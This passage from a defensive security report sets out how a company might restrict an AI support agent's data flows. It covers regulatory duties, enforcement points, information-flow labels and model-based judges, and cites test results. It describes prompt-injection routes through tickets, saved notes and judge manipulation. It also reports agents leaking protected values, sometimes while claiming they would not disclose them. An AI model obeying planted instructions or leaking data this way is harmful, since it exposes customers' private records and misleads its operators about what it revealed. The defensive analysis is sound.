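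An agent can still misuse a credential that it cannot see. GitHub gives the example of an agent that fills a repository with pointless issues. GitHub's system therefore holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then checks their type and number and removes any secrets. A workflow's author might allow at most three proposed code changes per run.

This approach, combined with removing the secrets tool, suits the support agent best. The security team's pass-or-fail program for path 2 is an example. The program must not let the agent run arbitrary commands with the key, because that would give the agent almost as much power as holding the key itself. The deployment system would fetch its own keys in the same way.

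### The Instagram account-recovery breach

Hiding a credential does not help if the program that uses it fails to check the request. Meta had this problem in 2026 with an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach began on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that it affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek explains that this figure is an upper limit, because the rightful owners may have opened some of the accounts Meta counted.

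A user could ask the tool to send a password-reset link to an email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system did not check whether the address belonged to the account because of a bug in "a separate code path". Strangers could receive the link, reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Meta says the tool itself "functioned as intended". The company disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back.

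Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video released by hackers in which someone simply asks the assistant to link an account to a new address. The assistant then sends a one-time code to that address. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, compared such assistants to human support staff whom an attacker can talk into granting access.

The case is good evidence that a company should not let an agent change accounts without reliably checking who is asking. It is weak evidence about prompt injection, because the attackers made their requests openly and did not need to hide instructions in anything the assistant read. It also does not show that a better model would have prevented the breach, because if Meta's explanation is right, an ordinary web form that used the same faulty code could have sent the links too.

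The tool appears to have had all three properties in Meta's own Rule of Two, since it took requests from strangers, had access to accounts and could start a password reset. The rule allows this combination if validation is reliable, but here the validation failed. To apply this lesson to its reply tool, the example company should have the software, rather than the agent, set the recipient to the address already on the ticket and refuse requests to send the answer elsewhere.

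### Sorting the support agent's paths

The Rule of Two would require supervision for every path except path 7, because the others all involve private data or a sensitive system. But if the company would not want a flow for any task, asking a person to approve it only creates a chance that they will approve it by mistake, so the security team forbids it. The team requires approval for a flow that is sometimes useful but where a mistake could be serious, and allows a flow if the company can correct most mistakes.

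| Path | Route | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tickets → code → reply | Require approval | A customer may need a short example, but not private source code |
| 2 | Tickets → secrets → reply | Forbid | No customer needs a live key |
| 4 | Tickets → code → deploy | Require approval | Repairs depend on this path, but a bad change affects every customer |
| 5 | Tickets → secrets → deploy | Forbid | The deployment system can fetch its own keys |
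| 6 | Tickets → customer records → deploy | Forbid | No repair requires one customer's data in the live service |
| 7 | Tickets → reply | Allow | The company can correct most false promises |
| 8 | Tickets → deploy | Require approval | A stranger may have written the code |

Path 3, from customer records to a reply, depends on the rules for regulated data.

The developers may object most to the ban on path 6, because the agent may need to know which features a customer's account uses to make a repair, and it gets that information from the customer's record. The company can meet this need with the method *L3M* uses for bug reports. A separate program reads the record and gives the agent only feature names from a fixed list. If the agent opens the full record, it cannot deploy anything for the rest of that session.

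They may also find that the permission for path 7 covers fewer replies than they expected. After almost every repair, the agent has read the source code, so its reply to the customer falls under path 1 and needs approval. They could avoid this by having a fresh session write the reply using only the ticket and a status such as "repaired" or "still under investigation". That session would have no code to leak, so a person would not need to read every message telling a customer that the fault is fixed.

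Requiring approval before deployment will slow down repairs, and its value depends on whether the reviewer reads the change carefully. The product director may want to drop the requirement once the agent has a good record. Dropping it would also reopen a route to the secrets, because an attacker who got code into production could use that code to read the live keys.

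## Adding controls where agents handle regulated data

Path 3, from tickets through customer records to a reply, still needs a rule. A ban suited path 2 because no customer ever needs a live key, but almost every customer record has a proper recipient outside the company. A customer who asks which features their account includes is entitled to an answer, and the agent has to look at the account to give it. The harm depends on whose record the agent reads, how much of it, and where the reply goes.

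Path 3 should therefore be a controlled flow, with conditions that satisfy the law as well as the security team. The example company's customers are businesses, but the customer records name people who work there and so contain personal data. Suppose some customers are in the European Union, some are American clinics, and most pay by card.

### What the law and the card industry require

The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Looking up a customer's features to answer their question fits the purpose of support. If the developers also let the agent search the records for customers who might buy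 a more expensive plan, the company would first have to show that this purpose was compatible with the original one.

Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, the data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* explains that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. The developers therefore can't justify requesting a field just because it might be useful to the agent.

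A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing, particularly with new technology, that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, the part of the law that covers these assessments, requires the company to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out its safeguards. The company may have to review the assessment when the risk changes.

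The privacy rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets a "minimum necessary" standard. Healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only as much of that data as the purpose requires. Exceptions include disclosures to a provider for treatment, but repairing a clinic's software is not treatment. If a clinic's ticket includes a patient's details, the support agent should see only what it needs to find the fault.

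The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds companies through their contracts with banks and card networks. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, limits access to card data to those with a business need and denies it to everyone else by default. Companies must log each individual's access to card data and keep the logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for analysis. A merchant may not keep a card's security code once the bank has authorised the payment, so agents should be banned from storing it after that point. The compliance officer should check the current official text of the American health rules and the card standard before turning them into settings.

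The company has to follow the existing GDPR for now, but the law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but the member states rejected it when they agreed their position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They also want clearer standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, warns that wider exemptions from impact assessments could weaken a safeguard meant to prevent harm. The European Parliament has not agreed a position, and *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December that Parliament's talks had paused.

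The UK GDPR now states that its purpose limitation rule covers data from any source, not just data a person supplied about themselves. This matters for an agent that gathers customer information from several systems.

### What regulators expect of agents

Data protection regulators have begun to apply these duties to agents. The British regulator published a short commentary in January 2026, and the Spanish one (the AEPD) followed with much longer guidelines on 18 February. Pliauškaitė writes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the AEPD was the first regulator in Europe to publish such elaborate guidance on agents.

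The AEPD treats an agent as a way of processing personal data rather than as a separate technology. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the AEPD warns that adding an agent to a service usually changes how the service processes data, so the organisation must review its compliance. The example company can't assume that an old assessment of its customer database covers the support agent.

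*AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (Iglesias) explains that the Spanish guidance also requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to design and document the data flows. The map of eight paths provides much of this documentation, but the compliance officer needs to add the model provider to it. Everything the agent reads goes into the model's context, so if another company runs the model, that company receives the customer's data before the agent writes a reply.

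### Turning duties into controls

Each duty can become a setting on a tool call or on the systems around it.

| Control | Duty behind it | Setting for the support agent | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter records | Data minimisation; minimum necessary | Return only the record of the ticket's verified author | Hide what a count or an error message reveals about other records |
| Remove fields | Data minimisation; minimum necessary | Return the plan and features | Keep out the same value when it arrives by another route |
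| Mask values | Data minimisation; limits on card data | Replace card numbers in ticket text | Recognise every way of writing a sensitive fact |
| Restrict recipients | Purpose limit; security | Reply only to the address on file | Protect a customer whose mailbox an attacker controls |
| Confine processing | Security; contracts with suppliers | Use an approved model provider and region | Prove what the provider does with the data |
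| Log access | Accountability; card-data logging | Record the agent, customer number, fields and time | Prevent the access |
| Limit retention | Storage limitation | Delete the session's data after the ticket closes | Recall a copy that someone has already received |

The order of the first three controls matters. The enforcement point that Millstone and colleagues built can narrow a query before it reaches the database. When the results come back, it filters whole records first, then removes fields and masks text. If it removed the customer number first, the record filter might have no way to match a record to a customer.

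Removing a field keeps its value out of one exchange, but the agent can still find that value elsewhere, as when a customer includes their phone number in a ticket. The agent may also work out a value it has never seen. In Millstone and colleagues' 3,621 trials, four final answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context. In another trial, the agent learned something from the number of records left after filtering. For example, suppose an agent can't see payment history but can search for customers with overdue bills. If it limits the search to one customer, it could learn whether that customer owes money by whether the search returns a record. The company should block searches on any field it hides.

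Masking is more reliable for some values than others. Card numbers have a known length, and the last digit is a check digit calculated from the rest, so a filter that tests it can ignore about nine in ten random digit strings of the right length. But the filter will miss a number that a customer spells out in words or splits between two messages. A sentence about a patient's operation has no fixed pattern. Millstone and colleagues promise only a best effort for masking free text, so it is safer to leave out fields such as staff notes. Masking a name also doesn't necessarily take a record outside the GDPR, because the company may still be able to tell who it describes.

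The company also has to decide what happens when a control breaks. Glean's *About agent access policies*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes rules that can block a call before it runs or remove items from its result. If a rule contains a typo, refers to an unknown field or takes too long to evaluate, the product skips the rule and the call goes ahead. Glean does this so that a faulty rule won't interrupt important work. Millstone and colleagues stop the call instead. Stopping the call suits customer records better, since a delayed answer does less harm than an unfiltered record.

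Glean recommends running a new rule for 7 to 14 days in a mode that reports violations without stopping them. A trial on real customer records would let real data through. The example company could run the trial on invented customer records instead, then start enforcing the rule before the agent gets access to real ones.

Technical controls only partly limit what a model provider can do with regulated data. Krishnaprasad writes in *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* that Salesforce's system, which it sells to other companies, masks sensitive data and prevents outside model providers from keeping customer data. The example company would need similar terms in its own contract, and under HIPAA it would generally need a business associate agreement with any provider that handles patient data for it. A region setting determines where the provider runs the model, but the compliance officer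 should also ask who can access the data from outside that region.

If the company logs the full text of every lookup and reply, the log can become a second store of the regulated data that the other controls are meant to protect. Logging record numbers and field names is usually enough to show who had access. If the security team needs the full text to investigate an attack, it should keep that text separately, restrict access to it and delete it sooner than the main log.

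### Bradesco's classification tree

The company can't work out new controls for every task, so it needs a way to sort tasks. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a classification tree that Rafael Cavalcanti, the chief data officer of the bank Bradesco, built for AI projects. The tree sorts projects by whether they use personal data, whether they respond live or work in batches, and whether a person has to take part. Together, the answers determine a project's risk level and controls. The description comes from a report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells computing services for agents, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations.

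Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations. The example company can reduce these to five by applying its existing path rules to every task without regulated data.

| Regulated data? | Live or batch? | Human needed? | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Explain a public feature | The ordinary rules for the path |
| Yes | Live | No | Tell a customer which features they have | One verified customer, listed fields, fixed recipient |
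| Yes | Live | Yes | Answer a complaint about a disputed charge | The same, and a person checks the reply |
| Yes | Batch | No | Count last month's faults by plan | Remove identities before the agent sees the data; return only group totals |
| Yes | Batch | Yes | Tell 400 customers that an outage affected them | A fixed list of recipients, a template, and a person's approval before sending |

The second question matters because a wrong live reply reaches one person, usually before anyone can check it, while a batch job can repeat one mistake 400 times but leaves time to check a sample first. For the monthly count, the company could redact sensitive data before processing, as organisations in the AWS report did with salary data and personnel decisions. Totals for very small groups can still identify someone, so the agent should not receive a total for a plan with only one customer.

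A person needs to check any reply that could seriously affect the customer or that the software can't check against a fixed rule. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Explaining a plan's features would rarely count as such a decision, but closing an account might.

A wrong answer to the tree's first question can lead to the wrong controls. Developers have an incentive to answer "no" because that gives them the fewest controls, so the data owner's label should determine the answer. A task can also change branches after it starts. If a clinic pastes a patient's details into a question about a public feature, the task now involves regulated data, and the software should move it to the stricter branch or pass it to a person.

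### From customer record to reply

Path 3 normally belongs in the live branch without human approval. Meta's Rule of Two allows this only if reliable validation replaces the human check, so the conditions below must provide that validation.

The company first needs to verify who wrote the ticket, because anyone can type a customer's email address into the public form. It could accept tickets from customers who have logged in, or send a one-time link to the address already on the account. Until the writer passes one of these checks, the agent can give general help but can't open a customer record.

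The software then supplies the customer number from the verified login. The agent's lookup tool doesn't accept a customer number, so a planted instruction can't use it to open another company's account. This is stricter than the owner policy's limit of five records per call, which would still let an agent collect 1,000 records in 200 calls. The ticket tool needs the same filter because other customers' tickets may also contain account details.

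The lookup returns only the plan and features. The card number should not reach the agent, even in masked form, because the agent doesn't need it to explain a feature. If a customer asks which card the company has on file, the agent can link to the billing page, where the customer can log in and see it.

The reply tool can send general help to the address on the ticket, but it should send any reply that contains account data to the address on file, which the company has already checked. If the two addresses differ, the tool should tell the agent only that it has sent the reply. Meta's Instagram breach shows why changes of address also need care. If someone has changed the account's address in the past week, for example, a person should handle the ticket.

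Suppose a clinic's office manager logs in and submits a ticket asking whether the account includes automatic backups. The ticket also contains a hidden instruction to list every clinic that uses the product. The agent may try to follow it, but the lookup returns only this clinic's plan and features, so a reply based on that record could only reveal information about the office manager's own account. The agent could still give a wrong answer about backups, but that risk falls under path 7, and the company can usually correct the error.

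These conditions give less protection when the customer is a business with several employees. A junior employee may have a login but no right to see what the business pays. The plan and features are probably safe to show to any employee, but payment history would need a second check on the person's role. The written rules have to state exactly which people may receive which data.

The agent should start each ticket with an empty context and no saved notes from other customers. To test the whole path, the security team can create two fictional customers, put a distinctive value in the second customer's record, and send tickets from the first that try to obtain it. The team should search the tool results as well as the replies, because the record filter has failed if the value reaches the agent, even if it doesn't appear in the reply.

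### Whether agents should handle sensitive data at all

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. Read literally, this advice would rule out path 3 rather than allow it with conditions.

They have good reasons. They describe agents as unpredictable and note that security tools and standards for them are immature. In their ticket-sorting example, the attacker who took over the scheduling component then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds, so one weak configuration exposes far more than the records needed for a ticket. A company that keeps agents away from sensitive data also doesn't have to rely on all its filters working.

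*A German Online Bank Improved Payment Trouble SLA from 48% to 85%* (Konishi, 2026) describes N26, which uses AI to process customers' card-payment disputes. The percentages in the title measure the bank's performance against its service target. According to AWS, U.S. Bank is moving towards agents that resolve customers' questions by voice, chat and text message without human involvement. *AI journey* (Albertson, 2026) describes a slower approach at Banco Santa Cruz, which is planning agents but putting data privacy and security first.

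These cases show that banks see enough value in the technology to use it near sensitive data, but they are weak evidence that doing so is safe. Two of the accounts come from AWS or an event it ran, and faster service doesn't show how often a customer received someone else's data. A bank may also have compliance staff and monitoring that the example company can't match.

The agencies' advice is most persuasive for an agent with open access to a whole database. It is less persuasive for a lookup that can return only two fields about one verified customer, because the controls have made the task less sensitive. But a company could use this argument to call almost anything low-risk, so it should ask what one session could expose if the agent did everything an attacker wanted within its remaining access. On path 3, a session could expose one customer's plan and features, which the example company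 can reasonably accept. It should not accept the risk of exposing patients' details or full card numbers, which the support agent doesn't need.

A clinic's ticket may still contain patient details that nobody asked for. The ticket form should tell customers to leave these details out, and software should send a person any tickets that appear to contain them. The software will miss some, because it has to recognise patient details in free text. If the company finds that this happens often, it should keep clinics' tickets away from the agent until it has a better way to separate out those with patient details.

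### Where compliance and security evidence part

The evidence record for path 2 shows whether an attacker could get a key and what the company would lose. For path 3, the compliance officer also has to record the purpose of the lookup, why the agent needs each field, who receives the data (including the model provider), and how long each copy is kept. The GDPR requires the company to be able to show that it complies, so the company needs these answers in writing even if no data leaks.

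A flow can be secure and still break the law. If the support agent used customer records to find sales prospects, every call might go through the enforcement point and every result might stay inside the company. An attack test would not catch the violation, because it would lie in what the records were used for.

Conversely, the company might have a careful impact assessment, a signed contract with its model provider and a complete log, and the agent could still follow instructions in a malicious ticket and send out another customer's record. Only testing the agent would show whether the controls work, because the documents show only what the company intended them to do.

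The two kinds of evidence also measure harm differently. A security team may rank a leak by how many records it exposes or what it costs the company. An impact assessment has to consider the people in those records. Sending one patient's diagnosis to the wrong inbox exposes few records, but it may be severe for the patient. If the company used only the security team's ranking, it could give that flow too little attention.

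The teams' goals sometimes conflict. Testers want realistic tickets, but real ones contain customers' data, so the company can use invented tickets modelled on real complaints. Investigators would like to keep complete transcripts for years in case they discover an old attack, but the GDPR limits how long the company can keep data that identifies people. The company can reduce what it stores by keeping a full transcript only when a reply triggers an alert. The compliance officer should approve the retention period, and the security team should confirm that it leaves enough time to notice a leak. If the team expects that to take six weeks, a four-week retention period is too short, because the relevant logs would be deleted before the team could investigate.

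## Writing the rules and enforcing them outside the model

The example company has now ruled on all eight of the support agent's paths. It forbids paths 2, 5 and 6, requires approval for 1, 4 and 8, allows 7, and allows 3 under conditions. The company still has to write these rules in a form that software can apply, and run that software where nothing the agent reads can influence it.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weak

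The quickest way to set a rule is to add a line to the agent's instructions, such as "never send a key to a customer". But the rule then relies on the model's judgement, and the model also reads the ticket, where an attacker can plant text that may make it ignore the rule.

Millstone and colleagues tested such rules by comparing agents given six written rules on handling data with agents given only a role and a list of tools. With the rules, the final answer contained an exact protected value in 3.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% without them. However, protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1%, and the agents still completed a forbidden change in 5.5%, compared with 8.1%. Because the rules mostly kept protected data out of the answers and did little to keep it from the model, a team that checked only the answers would have greatly overestimated how well the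 prompt worked.

An enforcement point outside the model has to block forbidden calls, but stating the rules in the prompt is still useful because the agent then wastes fewer calls on actions that will be blocked.

### One call from request to log

Suppose the support agent is working on the clinic's ticket about backups and asks the ticket tool for the 50 latest tickets that mention "backup" or "restore". In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the call would go through six steps:

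1. The platform attaches the support agent's identity to the call, separately from the arguments that the agent wrote.
2. The enforcement point translates the call into an action (list), a resource (tickets) and a set of arguments, and looks for rules that match. The result is to permit, deny or hold the call, and a held call expires as a denial if nobody decides in time.
3. The enforcement point narrows the request. It adds the condition that the tickets must belong to this clinic and lowers the limit from 50 to 5.
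4. It sends the narrowed request to the ticket system, using a credential that the agent never holds.
5. It filters the response. It drops any ticket from another customer, and any beyond the fifth in case the ticket system ignored the limit. Then it removes hidden fields and masks card numbers.
6. It logs the agent, the decision and the changes it made to the request and the response.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The agent's search is "backup OR restore". If the software adds "AND customer = this clinic" to the end, many query languages will apply the AND first. The search then returns every customer's tickets about backups, plus this clinic's tickets about restoring. The software has to put the agent's search in brackets before adding the condition, and Millstone and colleagues require it to refuse the call if it can't confirm that both conditions will hold. Their test system mishandled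 the combined conditions in 116 trials, and in 65 of those the search became too broad.

The fifth step needs a description of what the tool returns, because software can't reliably remove fields that aren't in the description. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For most tools, the platform team would have to write the description itself and update it whenever the server changed.

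### Labels for trust and readers

Rules that check one call at a time can't stop an agent from reading a key and then sending it in a reply. Information-flow control prevents this by tracking what the agent has already read. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether the data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written it, and who may read it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how to label anything derived from two pieces of data. If the first has trust t₁ and readers R₁, and the second has t₂ and R₂, the result has the label

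(the lower of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

Only B and C may read a text that draws on both items in the first section, because {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. If either item is untrusted, so is the text. If the agent then reads a third item, which only A and D may read, the intersection of {B, C} and {A, D} is empty, so nobody may read a text that draws on all three.

The enforcement point can't detect which parts of its context a model used, so it treats everything in the context as having influenced the next call. The session therefore has a label that combines the labels of everything the agent has read. This label can become more restrictive as the session goes on, but never less.

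For the support agent, suppose the customer, the support staff and the engineers may read a ticket. Only the customer and the support staff may read the customer's record, only engineers may read the source code, and only the deployment system may read a production secret.

| What the session has read | Trust | Who may read the result | Reply to the customer | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Untrusted | Customer, support staff, engineers | Passes | Fails |
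| Ticket and customer record | Untrusted | Customer, support staff | Passes | Fails |
| Ticket and source code | Untrusted | Engineers | Fails | Fails |
| Ticket and production secret | Untrusted | Nobody | Fails | Fails |

The last two columns apply two standard checks.

### The two checks

The first check, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action", tests whether any untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call or the arguments that matter. The second, "permitted flow", tests whether everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

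A tool that changes something must pass the first check. Deployment fails this check in every row of the table because the agent has read a stranger's ticket. The ticket's text could lead the agent to deploy a harmful change, no matter who is allowed to read the ticket.

For a tool that only sends data, passing either check is enough. Suppose a ticket contains a planted instruction and the agent follows it, but this customer may read everything in the session. The reply may be wrong or strange, but it can't leak anything. Suppose instead that an engineer asks the agent to send a customer a few lines of source code, and the session contains no untrusted text. The customer is not on the list of readers, but an employee decided to release the code and no outsider influenced the decision. *Flowsh* calls this kind of deliberate release "robust declassification". If the session fails both checks,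 an outsider may be steering private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

Some tools need both checks. Suppose the developers add a tool that issues a refund and emails the customer a receipt. Under the "either" rule, a planted instruction could trigger the refund, because the customer is allowed to read their own receipt. Because the tool makes a change and also sends data, it should pass both checks. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats many web browser actions this way. Submitting a form on a site where the user has an account sends data and may also commit the user to something.

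The company should also require the reader check for any data it would never want to release. In a session with no untrusted text, the "either" rule would let the agent send a production secret to anyone. The reader check would prevent this even when the cause is a mistake rather than an attack, and Li and colleagues found that agents often copy credentials to the wrong place by accident.

The table matches the rules the company has already chosen. Replies pass on paths 3 and 7, which the company allows, and fail on paths 1 and 2. Labels don't determine what should happen after a failure, so the security team still has to specify that a failed reply goes to a person when the session contains source code (path 1) and is refused outright when the session contains a secret (path 2). Labels also don't show whether a reply is true, so a false promise on path 7 passes both checks.

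### The ban on secrets, written twice

No agent may have untrusted input and a production secret in the same session. The support agent no longer has its secrets tool, but the ban covers every agent. Suppose the platform team has a maintenance agent that replaces expired keys and can also read tickets about login failures. The security team could write the ban in two ways.

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
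| Tool rule | If a session has called "Read tickets", deny "Read secrets". If it has called "Read secrets", deny "Read tickets". |
| Label rule | Deny "Read secrets" if anything in the session is untrusted. Once a session contains a production secret, keep out any result labelled untrusted. |

The tool rule is easy to understand, needs no labels, and takes only a few minutes to test. But it has to name every tool that reads untrusted text. If the platform team later adds a tool for reading web pages and forgets to update the rule, the agent can read an untrusted page and then a key.

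Even a complete list of tools does not cover the route through memory described earlier, in which an agent saves a note about a malicious ticket on Monday and opens it in a new session on Tuesday. If the maintenance agent then requests a key, the tool rule permits the call because Tuesday's session never called "Read tickets". Under the label rule, the note inherited the ticket's untrusted label on Monday, so opening it makes Tuesday's session untrusted and the enforcement point refuses the key.

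This only works if the note still has its label on Tuesday. *Flowsh* stores each file's label with the file, where the agent's commands can't change it, so a later session that opens the file inherits the restrictions. Labels are harder to keep when text moves between systems. If the company automatically copies tickets from its support system into a developers' tracker, the copies have no label unless the platform team sets one for everything that comes from the tracker. Zhou and Zhang count this among the main unsolved problems of agent access control, because a restriction must mean the same thing in every system that handles the data.

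Neither rule would catch a password that a developer left in the source code, because it would come from a code-reading tool and a file that nobody had labelled as secret. A filter that searches tool results for keys could catch some of these. The security team should use the label rule where labels are reliable and keep the tool rule as a backup, since the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

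### What labels cost

The software assumes that everything the agent has read influences everything it does, so labels restrict some harmless calls. *Flowsh* counts a file as read when a program opens it for reading, even if the program never reads its contents. It also gives one label to everything from a website, so a company's own pages on GitHub get the same label as a stranger's. According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier systems of this kind reduced the share of tasks that agents completed on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30%.

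One way to reduce this drawback is to keep untrusted text out of the model's context. The software replaces the text with a placeholder, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading the text itself. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a shopping page has a product name, a price and a customer review that contains a planted instruction. The agent's context includes the name and price, but has "[var_2]" in place of the review. The agent can have a second model, which has no tools, process the review and put the answer in another placeholder. It can also read the review, but then the whole session becomes untrusted.

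Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked websites they had built for the test, with 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five models. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker writes a model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Under the same assumption, more than half of the attacks succeeded against a defence that requires approval only when data moves between websites.

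The researchers had labelled every element of these websites correctly, but real websites have no such labels. Site operators would have to add them. Text that an operator forgets to label on a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so an unlabelled review could steer the agent. *Flowsh* lets a company choose the default for unlabelled files. Its example settings treat them as untrusted and readable only by the user, which is safer but causes more refusals.

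*Flowsh* also gives the clearest measure of the trade-off, comparing its system with a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for every action it couldn't show to be safe. On 17 office-style tasks, *Flowsh* needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

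### How well an enforcement point worked in tests

Millstone and colleagues ran the most detailed test of an enforcement point for business tools. They wrote 71 tasks for agents using imitations of two common systems, Jira (which tracks work) and ServiceNow (which handles IT requests). They ran each task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and controls, for a total of 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

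A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. In the main comparison, every agent had the same six written rules, with or without the enforcement point.

| Result | Written rules only | Rules and enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
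| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent fulfilled the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The last row counts trials in which the agent did the permitted work without a failure and without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it. This count rose even though agents fulfilled fewer requests, because most of the requests they had fulfilled before involved a failure.

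The table somewhat overstates the improvement because some of the 71 tasks are variations on the same scenario. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each scenario equally, failures fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9), and safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). A language model judged whether each answer was useful. With a second judge, the gain in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points.

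A company can't tell from the fall in fulfilled requests how often the enforcement point would interfere with a normal request. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the rules were meant to deny or hold, and with the enforcement point in place the agents fulfilled none of them. They fulfilled 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the software removed or changed some data, and 90.0% on the only five tasks where it changed nothing.

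In the same test, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields as well raised this to 69.4%, masking whole values and limiting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns inside free text raised it to 100%. A product that can only switch whole tools on or off can't apply these later controls, so it must either deny the tool or let the sensitive field through.

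Some failures remained. In 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, the agent gave the four answers mentioned earlier, which contained protected values it had never seen. Each value was an email address that the agent had worked out from a person's name and the company's address format, in some cases while explaining that it would not disclose the address. In the trial where the number of records leaked information, the agent had searched on a hidden email field. It found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh", which revealed part of the field's contents.

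Blocking agents from searching on hidden fields would prevent this last leak. But the owner's rules may need to filter on the same fields, so the software has to track whether each condition came from a rule or from the agent. Millstone and colleagues also suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting the number of searches. They did not test any of these measures.

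The results call for caution because Redpanda's employees tested their own company's product, chose the tasks, wrote the rules and built the imitation systems. They also released the code and transcripts, so others can check the figures. In 20 tasks, another model played an attacker and changed tactics after each reply. It caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs with written rules alone and 0.9% with the enforcement point. But the attacker was not told how the enforcement point worked. The tests also used a simplified version of the product, with no live systems and no calls that resumed after approval. Newer models may follow the written rules better, which would narrow the gap.

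### Rules that a second model judges

Fixed rules need conditions that software can test, such as a field name, a recipient or an amount. "Don't promise the customer anything we haven't agreed to" is not such a condition, but a second model could read the reply and judge whether it complies.

Google Cloud sells this as semantic governance policies. An administrator writes a rule in ordinary English, and a language model applies it to each tool call that the agent proposes. The judging model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the available tools and the proposed call. It checks whether the call fits what the user wanted. If someone asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the call fails. It also checks whether the call complies with the written rules, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. If the call fails either check, a gateway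 removes it from the response of the agent's model before the agent can run it.

A compliance officer can read and change these rules without a programmer. The rules can also cover conditions that would be hard to code, such as whether someone has properly approved an invoice. But the judge is a language model that reads the conversation, which may contain the attacker's text. An instruction that manipulates the agent might also work on the judge, and an attacker can write a separate instruction for each. In the tests of nine defences described earlier, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked under sustained attack, while a filter in ordinary code did not. Google Cloud says its policies complement access controls and do not replace them.

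Millstone and colleagues tested a different kind of judge, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model that read each of the agent's messages and could replace it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 58.6% of trials still failed, compared with 61.9% for written rules alone. The judge received only the messages, after the agent had already read the data or made the change. It also needed 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. Google's judge acts before each call, which avoids this timing problem, so the result provides little evidence about how well Google's judge would resist an attacker.

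The two designs also differ in what they return to the agent after a refusal. Google's returns a written reason so that the agent can explain the refusal to the user. The design by Millstone and colleagues returns only a general failure, because the name of a rule or the reason for it could help an attacker decide what to try next. The second choice seems safer for a public support agent, where the user may be the attacker. Employees using an internal agent would probably benefit more from an explanation.

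The example company could use both kinds of rule if the judging model can only refuse calls that the fixed rules permit. If the judge then approves a call by mistake, the agent can still do only what the fixed rules allow. A $75 limit on refunds should be a fixed rule, since comparing two numbers needs no judgement. The judge would be more useful on path 7, where it could stop replies that appear to promise money or a delivery date. It will miss some, but the company had been willing to allow that path with no check.

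### Calls that miss the enforcement point

Even a correct rule has no effect on calls that are never checked against it. Calls usually escape checking because of an ordinary design decision, often the decision to offer the same function in more than one way.

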